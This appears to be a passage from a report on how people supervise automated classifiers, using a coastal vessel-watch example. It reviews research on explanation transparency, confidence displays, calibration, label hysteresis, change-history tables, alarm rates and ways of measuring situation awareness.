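Twelve of the 17 studies tested people who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Many papers reported their statistics too poorly for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect, so the review can give the direction of the findings but not their size.

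Some of the best evidence from professionals comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators. When the display showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, operators responded faster and noticed more deviations. When separate screens described an automated system that ran the whole plant, operators noticed fewer deviations and checked less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. The two arrangements also involved different kinds of automation, so the position of the information may not fully explain the results. The findings still favor putting the classifier's reasons beside the vessel's track instead of in a separate window.

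#### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A supervisor can reject a correct label or accept a wrong one, and transparency may affect these two errors differently. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured both in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In their study, 131 students each made 200 decisions about which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. The students had to consider travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, how important each was for that mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

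With low transparency, students saw only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, its calculated scores, and a symbol for every condition it had included. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on its chart. Every student used both versions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
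|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85–87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

In 100 decisions, students accepted about four more correct recommendations with high transparency than with low, but still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones in both conditions. With high transparency they were also faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more. Tatasciore and colleagues rightly conclude that transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. In this experiment, transparency did not help people catch wrong labels, which is mainly what the watch officer is there to do.

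In the practice trials, the same students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time without any advice. Judging by the acceptance and rejection rates, they scored about the same with the Recommender and low transparency, and about 87% with high transparency. The comparison is rough, since there were only 20 practice trials and they always came first, but it suggests that advice without reasons mostly saved the students time.

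Other experiments differ on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. In three studies in the review, transparency helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

#### When the automation is usually right

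In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to test whether the benefit depends on how reliable the advice is. Each of the 193 participants received 120 recommendations from a Recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of them and had either medium or high transparency. Medium transparency showed the Recommender's final scores, and high transparency also showed how it had reached them. Participants got credit for accepting correct advice only if they also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. This was a stricter test because a recommendation could be right despite a mistake in the calculation.

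With medium transparency, participants did worse when the advice was correct but came from a less reliable Recommender. With high transparency that difference disappeared, presumably because participants could see when the less reliable Recommender had calculated correctly.

Raising transparency from medium to high did not help participants catch the more reliable Recommender's rare errors. They rejected 67% of its wrong advice with medium transparency and 65% with high transparency. With high transparency, they rejected 76% of the less reliable version's wrong advice. This difference between the two versions was statistically significant in a planned comparison, but the broader test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

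Gegoff and colleagues think participants examined the reasons less closely when the advice was usually right. They did not record where participants looked, so participants may instead have read the reasons and failed to understand them. If lack of checking is the cause, the problem should be worse with a classifier that makes errors even less often.

In both experiments, people could find an overlooked condition only by noticing that a symbol was missing. An explicit line such as "not considered: position of the cable" might be easier to notice, but neither experiment tested one. Such a line could work only for omissions that the designers already knew about. It would also have to appear only where it mattered, since an officer who saw the same warning beside 200 vessels would soon stop reading it.

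### Does a confidence display help?

A confidence display might be a simple solution to this problem, since it could show the supervisor which reasons are worth checking. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in the same experiment. For 67 of their 131 students, the Recommender's advice came with the words "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told these students, accurately, that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time.

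| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 90% | 60% |
| Correct advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |

Students used the confidence information. When the Recommender was only "somewhat confident", they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. These effects roughly cancelled out, and students with the confidence display did no better overall than students without it. The researchers had thought low confidence might prompt students to study the additional reasons, but it did not make those reasons more useful.

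Most of the wrong recommendations that students accepted were marked "somewhat confident". In every 100 recommendations, five were wrong and marked "highly confident", and students accepted about two of them. Another 20 were wrong and marked "somewhat confident", and students accepted about five of those. Students knew that "somewhat confident" advice was doubtful, but they still had to work out which recommendations were wrong.

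#### Why pilots benefited

In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, a neural network advised pilots about ice forming on their aircraft, and some of the pilots saw a continually updated graph of the network's confidence. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, these pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only how reliable the system was overall.

The most convincing explanation for the different results is how well the confidence level indicated whether the advice was right. In the icing experiment, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25% of the time. A pilot who rejected all low-confidence advice without examining it would have been right three times out of four, and some pilots reported doing this. A student who rejected everything the Recommender marked "somewhat confident" would have been right only 40% of the time.

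By rejecting low-confidence advice, the pilots also rejected some that was correct. A watch officer can use the same rule if the low-confidence labels on her display are wrong more often than right. If they are right 60% of the time, low confidence is only a reason to look more closely, and she needs the time and evidence to do so.

The experiments also tested different people, pilots in one and students in the other, and gave their comparison groups different information. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may help more when people have other tasks and little time to check advice, as in some experiments with graded alarms. Their students had up to 25 seconds for each decision and no other task.

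Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an automated aid. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence as a rating, as odds or as a percentage did not help people use the aid better.

Combat identification, where a soldier has to tell friend from foe before firing, is closer to classifying vessels. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, and Neyedli and colleagues (2009, 2011) studied automated aids for this task. Chen and colleagues report that in Neyedli's 2009 study, an interface that showed the automation's reliability led people to rely on the automation more appropriately. This can be reconciled with the Recommender experiment, where students also relied less on the less trustworthy advice, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall.

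#### Numbers, words and pictures

Percentages are hard to interpret near the ends of the scale. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, point out that the difference between 95% and 99% looks small, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. For the watch officer, this would be the difference between 25 and five wrong labels in 500.

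In several experiments, people made no better decisions with numbers than with words such as "likely", even for moderate probabilities. Pictures sometimes worked better than either. In an experiment by Finger and Bisantz, people had to decide whether an icon represented something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). The researchers degraded the icon more when the identification was more doubtful. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than those who also saw the probabilities.

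A faded icon could work well for showing low confidence on a crowded map, where the officer has no time to read 200 percentages. But fading must have only that meaning. If the display already fades old readings, the officer can't tell whether a faint icon marks a doubtful label or an old reading.

Cha and colleagues also describe results by Stowers and others in which marking an outcome as uncertain helped even without a number, especially when the display could explain the uncertainty. An officer can work out what to do next from "Uncertain: no position for 15 minutes" but not from "62%". Riveiro and others found that operators trusted a system more when it showed the likelihood of its suggested identity, but more trust helps only if the suggestions are accurate enough to justify it.

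### Calibration

A confidence figure is useful only if it is roughly accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. The organisation can check this by finding out what a sample of vessels were really doing.

As well as being well calibrated, the confidence has to separate right labels from wrong ones, as it did strongly in the icing experiment. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of vessels correctly and gives every label a confidence of 95%. It is perfectly calibrated, but the figure cannot help the officer decide which vessel to examine.

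A classifier can also be well calibrated on average and badly wrong where it matters. In this invented example, it gives 1,000 vessels the label "fishing" with 95% confidence:

| Place | Labels | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 980 | 940 | 96% |
| Near a cable | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A check of all 1,000 labels would find the classifier perfectly calibrated, but the officer mostly needs the confidence figure near the cable, where it is no better than a coin toss. An organisation should therefore check calibration separately for the places and kinds of vessel where errors would do the most harm. There will be few such cases, so the estimates will be rough. If the organisation verifies 50 labels near cables and finds 40 correct, the true rate could plausibly be about 70% to 90%.

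#### Unfamiliar cases

A learned classifier can be most confident about the cases it knows least about. Suppose engineers train one to tell fishing from navigation by speed alone, using examples of vessels that towed nets at 2 to 4 knots and vessels that travelled faster. A common type of model might learn this formula, where *v* is the speed in knots:

chance of fishing = 1 / (1 + e<sup>2(*v* − 4)</sup>)

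| Speed (knots) | Confidence in "fishing" |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.97% |

The classifier labels a vessel drifting at 1 knot with a dead engine as "fishing" with 99.8% confidence, although its training examples included nothing so slow. It gives a real trawler at 3 knots only 88%. The formula calculates confidence from the speed's distance from the 4-knot boundary, not from how closely the vessel resembles the training examples. The probabilities of the classifier's only two categories must also add up to 100%, even when a vessel belongs to neither, as a drifting one does.

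Classifiers that use many measurements can fail in the same way, because a case can be far from the boundary between two categories and also far from every example of either.

People may rely on the figure when it is least reliable. Hoenig and Stephens (2020), in *Decision Making Using Automated Estimates in the Classification of Novel Stimuli*, trained people to sort two sets of unfamiliar images, then gave them an automated estimate of which set each new image belonged to. Participants relied more on the estimate as uncertainty increased. This is sensible if the software still performs well on images that people find difficult, but an unusual vessel may be difficult for both the officer and the classifier.

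One remedy is a separate check on whether a case resembles the training examples. In the example, software could compare the drifting vessel's speed with the slowest speed in the training data and change the label to "unknown: slower than any known example". If the classifier uses only speed, however, this check would miss a vessel dragging an anchor at 3 knots. That speed is ordinary, and the classifier does not measure the anchor or the cable, which are what make the case unusual.

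### When the label keeps changing

A classifier usually turns a score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. When the score stays close to the threshold, small random errors can make the label flip back and forth. Suppose the slowing vessel's score for "fishing" takes these values over five minutes:

| Minute | Score | Single threshold at 0.5 | Change only at 0.6 upwards or 0.4 downwards |
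|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | Navigation | Navigation |
| 2 | 0.53 | Fishing | Navigation |
| 3 | 0.47 | Navigation | Navigation |
| 4 | 0.55 | Fishing | Navigation |
| 5 | 0.46 | Navigation | Navigation |

The label changes four times with the single threshold, although the score barely moves. With two thresholds, the label stays "navigation" throughout because the score never reaches 0.6. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

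Averaging the scores would not have solved the problem here, because the running average (0.48, 0.505, 0.493, 0.508, 0.498) still crosses 0.5 four times. With more readings, the average would eventually stay on one side of 0.5, unless the true score was almost exactly 0.5.

Hysteresis makes the label slower to reflect a real change. If the score rises steadily from 0.46 by 0.02 a minute, it reaches 0.5 after two minutes and 0.6 after seven. In those five extra minutes, a vessel at 3 knots travels a quarter of a nautical mile. The thresholds do not have to be symmetrical, so a designer can have the software apply a label that needs attention readily and drop it reluctantly. For instance, the software could switch to "possible engine trouble" at 0.5 and drop that label only when the score falls to 0.3.

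The label also depends on the score's earlier values. Two vessels with a score of 0.55 may have different labels because one score rose from 0.3 and the other fell from 0.8. An officer who does not know the rule could reasonably think the software is broken.

A steady label can also hide uncertainty. If the score varies between 0.42 and 0.58 for an hour, hysteresis keeps "navigation" on the screen, although "fishing" is about as likely. The display could show "undecided: navigation or fishing" whenever the score is between the two thresholds. The label would then flicker when the score hovers around 0.4 or 0.6, so "undecided" needs its own hysteresis.

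Repeated label changes are useful to know about because they may mean that the case fits none of the categories. The display can keep the label steady and add a note such as "score crossed 0.5 four times in 5 minutes", so the officer knows about the instability without having to watch for it.

The track must survive any change to its label. The software in the Tempe test car discarded a pedestrian's movement history each time it relabelled her. The safest arrangement is to store the measurements in the track and attach each label to it as a dated entry. The vessel then keeps the same track number, speed history and measured course when its label changes from "navigation" to "unknown". Developers can test this by replaying a recorded track and forcing the label to change every second. The plotted speed and measured course should exactly match those in a replay without label changes.

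The officer's corrections need the same protection. If she changes "fishing" to "possible engine trouble" after a radio call, the classifier should not replace her label a minute later because the speed still fits fishing. It can show its conflicting label beside hers, with the time and the reason, and leave the decision to her.

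## Drawing attention to important changes

Even an excellent display of the slowing vessel doesn't help an officer who is looking at a different one, and with 60 vessels on her map, she nearly always is. People are bad at noticing changes that happen while they are looking elsewhere. Psychologists call this change blindness. Sudden movement normally attracts attention, but an officer who looks back afterwards sees only the new situation and has to compare it with her memory of the old one.

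DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, measured change blindness on a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest. Participants had to pick out the object that had changed. They needed two or more attempts on nearly a third of the trials, and on 15% they made three wrong choices, after which they did no better than guessing. Durlach also found that people using an army display noticed an icon change less than half the time when it happened just as they finished another task.

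*Supporting dynamic change detection*, a study from Université Laval in Quebec, used eye tracking to show that people missed some changes because they never looked at them and missed others while looking straight at them. A busy officer could read "3.0 knots" without noticing that the vessel had slowed from 8 knots.

### Change-history tables

One remedy is software that detects changes and lists them. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John designed such a tool, CHEX ("Change History Explicit"), for naval air defence. Each row of its table gives the time of a change, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a row highlights that aircraft on the map, along with its other changes in the table. A row for the coastal watch might read "14:32, vessel 27, slowed from 8 to 5 knots in 12 minutes".

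In Smallman and St. John's first test, summarised in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (2005), students monitored 13 or 40 simulated aircraft and reported the most threatening changes. Some of these changes happened while the students were doing a minute of mental arithmetic. Students with an ordinary display correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task. On the crowded display, CHEX improved the speed of identification by 80% over the ordinary display and by 40% over a plain table combined with red circles around the changed aircraft. The circles cluttered the map and all looked alike.

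*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) reports a second test, in which 35 people were divided among five displays. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. Five times per scenario the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

| Display | Changes reported | Average time to report a change: screen visible / during an interruption | Main weakness |
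|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 17 / 23 seconds | People had to infer changes from the current situation |
| Replay at 20 times normal speed | 60% | 22 / 32 seconds | Watching it took time and changes stayed hard to see |
| Replay with changed aircraft marked | Nearly 80% | Not given | The marks disappeared when the replay ended |
| Map with changed aircraft marked | Nearly all | Not given | People often guessed wrongly what had changed |
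| CHEX | 100% | 1 / 10 seconds | Several changes waited after each interruption |

The times exclude the interruptions. The map with markers produced the most errors of the five displays, because a triangle beside an aircraft shows that something has changed but not what. The plain replay was worse than no aid. It made people repeat their original search at high speed, so those who had missed a change the first time could easily miss it again. Participants still used it more than 30 times per scenario and remained enthusiastic about it.

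The perfect score for CHEX is less impressive because the test was easy. The software detected the changes that participants had to report, apparently without mistakes, so they could copy each row of the table. A real system would miss some changes and list many trivial ones. Participants also had no other work while the map was visible.

#### Tables and other work

The Laval researchers rebuilt CHEX inside a naval simulator and had 51 students classify aircraft, judge how soon each threat would arrive and fire at hostile aircraft, as well as notice changes. Students with the CHEX table missed more changes than students without it and reported a higher workload. The table helped only in a second experiment, where students just had to detect changes. Both experiments used the same simulator, so the most likely explanation is that the table gave students more to read when they had little attention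 to spare.

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, found much the same after interruptions. They gave 62 students defending a simulated ship a change-history table, a timeline of when each aircraft would come close, or no aid. Students with either aid took longer to resume work after an interruption, their decisions stayed slow for longer, and they defended the ship less well. Their eye movements suggested that they took in less of the display. A similar table had improved situation awareness in the same simulator in earlier research, so an aid can apparently improve situation awareness but still worsen performance.

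These scenarios had at most ten aircraft at once, few enough to check one by one. The officer cannot check 60 vessels that way, so she may gain more from a table than the students did. But if she also answers the radio and directs the patrol boat, her organisation should test the table while she performs those duties.

### Returning after an interruption

St. John and Smallman's *Getting Back Up to Speed* (2006) divides the officer's recovery from an interruption, such as a five-minute telephone call, into recalling what she was doing, finding what has changed and working out what it means. The paper concentrates on finding the changes because most earlier research used tasks that did not change during interruptions. In the 35-person test, people with only a map missed 48% of the changes that occurred during interruptions. They also missed 30% of those that occurred while they were watching,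 so preventing interruptions would have eliminated less than half of the misses.

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, thought replay had failed partly because users could not choose what to see. They built a timeline with an icon for each event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. A second version could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

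Scott and colleagues had nine students supervise four unmanned aircraft for 35 minutes and leave the room six times, for about two minutes each. Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. When the situation was complicated, students tended to recover faster by jumping between events than by watching an animation, probably because the animation included the uneventful stretches in between. With only nine students divided among three conditions, these results are tentative at best. Scott and colleagues also call an improvement in simple decisions significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is above even their lenient threshold of 0.1.

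The students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for new threats and targets, and mostly ignored those for routine changes in an aircraft's status until they had to write a report.

A follow-up study, *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008), put a timeline on a tablet beside three large wall screens. Only two participants clicked on it, and people disliked looking back and forth. Among participants with military training, those who had the timeline took an average of 25 seconds longer to recover from interruptions. Decisions tended to be better with the timeline, but with 12 participants the difference was not statistically significant. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings continued with the idea in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*. People in that later study recovered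 faster and more accurately with assistance, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

For the coastal watch, the best main aid is probably a short list of marked events next to the map, with a way to open the map as it was at each event. Replay has little to recommend it in that role.

### The arithmetic of alarms

A list of changes becomes an alarm system once the software decides which changes deserve the officer's attention. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass in a day and 10 of them deserve it. The classifier catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

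| | Deserve attention | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 50 | About 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 940 | About 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the alarms are true. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that deserve attention, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

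As with the Patriot's missile labels, the cause is the large number of harmless cases. For half of the alarms to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the harmless vessels.

The alarms are still useful because a flagged vessel is about 15 times as likely to deserve attention as one picked at random. If each examination takes two minutes, the officer can check all the flagged vessels in about two hours, while checking all 1,000 vessels would take about 33 hours.

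A supervisor may stop examining alerts if many of them are false. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for this "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to a system that often raises false alarms. Dixon and Wickens found it in a simulation of unmanned aircraft, where frequent false alarms made people slower and less accurate in responding to alerts. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) cites similar desensitisation in health care, mining and construction.

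The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Madhavan and colleagues found that people lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy cases, even when it was perfect on the difficult ones. A false alarm about a moored barge may therefore reduce trust more than one about a trawler behaving oddly. Yet in a luggage-screening experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, people detected threats more accurately when the false alarms were for objects that looked nothing like a threat, perhaps because obvious mistakes are easy to dismiss even if they annoy people.

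If false alarms change the officer's behaviour, the classifier that catches the most vessels may not be the one that helps her find the most. In this comparison, the shares of alarms she examines are invented:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels deserving attention that it flags | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless vessels that it flags | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 41% |
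| Share of alarms she examines | 60% | 95% |
| Vessels deserving attention that she examines | 5.4 | 6.7 |

To choose between the two settings, an organisation has to know how accurate the classifier is and find out how its officers respond.

#### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than one level, depending on how likely it is to be true. Suppose the software marks 10 of the same 59 alarms as "urgent", of which six are true, and the other 49 as "check", of which three are true. The officer now has a short list in which 60% of the alarms are true and a long one in which about 6% are.

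Separating urgent alarms from "check" alarms lets the officer respond to the urgent ones at once and go through the others in a quiet period, without changing what the classifier detects. But if she learns that "check" alarms are wrong 94% of the time, she may stop opening them, and she would then miss four of the ten vessels instead of one. Going through the 49 "check" alarms takes about an hour and 40 minutes a day. If nobody has that time, the organisation is effectively using the strict setting.

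### Target cueing and fatigue

Smith and colleagues tested whether alarms are most useful to tired supervisors. They studied military personnel trained to search sonar scans of the sea floor for threats such as mines, a task in which operators can go through an entire set of scans without finding one. Software highlighted possible targets, but these cues missed some targets and marked some harmless objects. The researchers analysed results from 36 people who stayed awake for more than 24 hours and completed four sessions, one without cueing while they were alert and three with cueing as they grew tired.

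Detection accuracy stayed stable across the sessions with cueing. But participants came to trust the cueing less, although its behaviour had not changed, and their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. Unreliable confidence ratings matter because commanders use them to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat. A coastal watch might ask for a second opinion when an officer at the end of a night shift says she is sure.

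No participants in the experiment worked without cueing while tired, so it cannot show whether cueing protected their accuracy or it would have held up anyway. The loss of trust could be due to fatigue or to false alarms, since participants had experienced more of both by the later sessions.

### What to flag and in what order

St. John and Smallman suggest simple "trip wires", rules that pick out changes for a person to consider. The choice of rule determines whether the officer is alerted to the slowing vessel. A rule that flags a loss of one knot within a minute would miss it, since it loses only a quarter of a knot per minute. A rule that flags a loss of 3 knots within 20 minutes would catch it at the twelfth minute, when its speed has dropped to 5 knots.

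An alarm triggered by the change of label to "fishing" would go off about four minutes later, and few people would find that label worrying. Trip wires should therefore respond to behaviour as well as labels. They also need exceptions, such as for vessels that slow down on their way into harbour.

The order of the list matters when several changes are waiting. Newest first is easy to understand, but the newest change may be trivial. For the coastal watch, a better measure is the time left before a vessel reaches the cable minus the time the patrol boat needs to get there:

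| Vessel | Reaches the cable in | Patrol boat needs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | −4 minutes |
| B | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| C | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

Vessel A should be at the top of the list, even though vessel B will arrive first, because the officer can no longer rely on the patrol boat and has to call the crew now. The list should not change order while she is reading it, or she may select the wrong vessel.

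St. John and Smallman also want notices to be unobtrusive. A pop-up window covers part of the map and interrupts the user even when the change is trivial. A row at the side of the screen with a quiet sound is less disruptive. They make an exception for people returning from an interruption. In a test of mission supervision, these people did better when new messages appeared directly on the map. Catching up was their main task at that point, so the benefit of the messages outweighed the clutter.

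When the officer selects an alarm, it should open the vessel's track, with the change marked on it and the cable in view. If it opened only the label, she would know that something had happened but have to guess the rest, as the people with the red triangles did.

### Vessels without an alarm

Better alarms give the officer less reason to look at anything else. Smith and colleagues describe "satisfaction of search", in which people stop looking once they have found a target. People may also assume that the software has already found everything, which in the example would lead the officer to miss one vessel a day.

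Random checks are a poor way to find it. If she spent an hour each day examining 30 of the 941 unflagged vessels at random, she would find the missed one about once a month. But suppose 30 unflagged vessels pass close to a cable each day, and half of the missed vessels are among them. If she spent the hour on those 30, she would find one every two days on average. Random checks are still useful for estimating how often the classifier misses something, including where nobody expects it to.

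Fading the less important cases makes the others easier to find. St. John and Smallman report that fading substantially improved performance in an air-defence task. But it depends on the same kind of rules as the alarms, so the software will probably fade a vessel that the alarms miss. The software could keep every vessel near a cable at full brightness, whatever its label or score.

### Explaining many cases at once

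Explanations that help with one vessel can become a burden when ten need attention at once. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examines an interface for supervising several search drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, a box showed the event, the drone's response and the reasons for it. For example, a drone that detected mist would fly lower and slower to see better.

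In a design exercise, 26 students who knew the technology watched recordings of simulated missions, with a good explanation beside every drone, and described what was happening. The researchers report that 83% could not understand or check all the events that occurred at the same time. The exercise had no comparison group without explanations, so some of the difficulty may have come from the number of events rather than the text. Still, the explanations did not make the whole scene understandable.

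Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then shortened the explanations, paired each event with the drone's response and put the relevant video frames in the same box. They reserved blinking for emergencies that needed manual control. The full box now appeared only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. Otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own.

Showing an explanation only when confidence is low is risky, because software can report high confidence when it misclassifies unfamiliar cases. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. If its confidence had been high, the new design would have left out the explanation that could expose the mistake. The coastal watch could show the full explanation whenever confidence is low or a vessel is close to a cable, and keep it one click away in other cases.

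## Testing whether supervisors understand the situation

Several displays that seemed sensible did badly once people used them. Replay slowed people down, and a change-history table made students miss more changes when they had other work. An organisation therefore has to test a new display with the people who will use it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve situation awareness, but that testers have no single standard way to measure it.

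### A test for the coastal watch

Suppose the coastguard wants to know whether a new display, which shows trends and the cable, is better than its current one. It could run a test like this:

1. Recruit working watch officers with different amounts of experience, none of whom helped design the display. Assign them to the two displays at random and train both groups to the same standard.
2. Build scenarios from recorded traffic for which patrol reports or later tracks show what the vessels were really doing. Keep the usual share of harmless vessels and the officers' other duties, such as answering the radio.
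3. Insert wrong labels of the kinds the real classifier produces, about as often as it produces them. If it mislabels one vessel in 100, a two-hour session with 100 vessels should contain one wrong label.
4. Record performance, meaning which wrong labels each officer notices, how long she takes, and how many correct labels she overrules by mistake.
5. Measure understanding in separate sessions, by asking questions about the situation.
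6. Set the pass criteria before the first session.

A supervisor's performance does not always reflect her understanding. An officer who distrusts every label will catch all the wrong ones without understanding any of them, so the test must also count the correct labels she overrules. Another officer may understand exactly what a vessel is doing but respond too late because the radio is busy. Questions that test understanding should be asked in separate sessions from those that measure performance, because a question about vessel 27 prompts the officer to look at it.

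### Freezing the task: SAGAT

The best-known way to measure understanding is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester stops a simulation at a moment the supervisor cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks her what was happening. The simulation then resumes, and the tester compares her answers with the simulation's records.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used freezes of this kind with 31 people in a simplified flight simulator. They wrote 91 questions from a goal-directed task analysis and asked 18 of them at each of 12 freezes. The questions tested perception (for example, whether a fuel pump was on), comprehension (whether a tank's fuel level was rising) and projection (whether that level would pass a limit within 30 seconds).

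If the simulation froze while the coastal watch officer's vessel was one nautical mile from the cable, she might get these questions:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which vessels are within 3 nautical miles of the cable? | 12, 27 and 41 |
| Perception | How fast is vessel 27 moving? | 3 knots (accept 2 to 4) |
| Comprehension | Which vessels have slowed by more than 3 knots in the past 20 minutes? | 27 |
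| Comprehension | Which vessel most needs a radio call, and why? | 27, because it has slowed and turned towards the cable |
| Projection | When will vessel 27 reach the cable at its present speed and course? | In 20 minutes (accept 15 to 25) |
| Projection | If the patrol boat left now, would it get there first? | No, it needs 24 minutes |

Other freezes should include questions about harmless vessels, or the officers will soon learn which vessels matter. Most questions should also have more than two possible answers. Smith and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions, and their participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of 6. Someone who knew 62% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

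The display can change what a question measures. On the current display, an officer has to compare several readings to work out that vessel 27 has slowed. If the new display shows "down 5 knots in 20 minutes", she only has to read it. A higher score would be a benefit, but it would not show that she understands what the change means. The test therefore needs some questions that neither display answers directly, such as which vessel to call.

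SAGAT is unsuitable for a live watch because it requires freezing the task, which is impossible with real ships. It also requires the officer to answer from memory, so she gets no credit for knowing where to find a vessel's speed. Researchers disagree about whether the freezes do any harm. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines the findings of 14 systematic reviews, reports that none of 11 studies found that freezes harmed performance or raised workload. However, it also reports that some reviewers think a freeze may alter the awareness it is meant to measure. The paper tentatively recommends SAGAT as the best current practice.

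### Asking during the task: SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. A signal alerts the officer that a question is waiting, and she accepts it when she has time. The tester then asks something like "Is vessel 27 faster or slower than ten minutes ago?" and records her answer and how long it takes. An officer who already knows can answer at once, while one who has to search the display takes longer, so knowing where to look also improves an officer's score.

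In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a supervisor can postpone a question until the work is quieter, so the test may miss the moments when she knows least. The questions also give her more to do. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods using 243 studies. It measured how often each detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, for instance between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended and in 85.5% of all 152 studies that used it. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Endsley developed SAGAT, so an independent check would be useful.

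### Self-ratings: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is much cheaper. After a session, the officer rates ten items. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity, four concern the attention she could supply, and three concern her understanding. The score is

SART = understanding + supply − demand

Suppose two officers rate each item from 1 to 7. Both give 5 for every item on supply and understanding. The first officer missed the slowing vessel and had a quiet watch, so he or she gives 2 for each item on demand. The second noticed the vessel and worried about the cable, so he or she gives 5 for each.

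| | Understanding | Supply | Demand | SART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the vessel | 15 | 20 | 6 | 29 |
| Noticed the vessel | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The officer who missed the vessel gets the higher score. Real ratings have similar problems. In most of the studies that Endsley reviewed in 2020, SART did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM. It did correlate with workload, and she argues that self-ratings mainly reflect people's workload and their confidence in their own awareness. People may also rate their awareness more highly after a good result, regardless of what they knew at the time.

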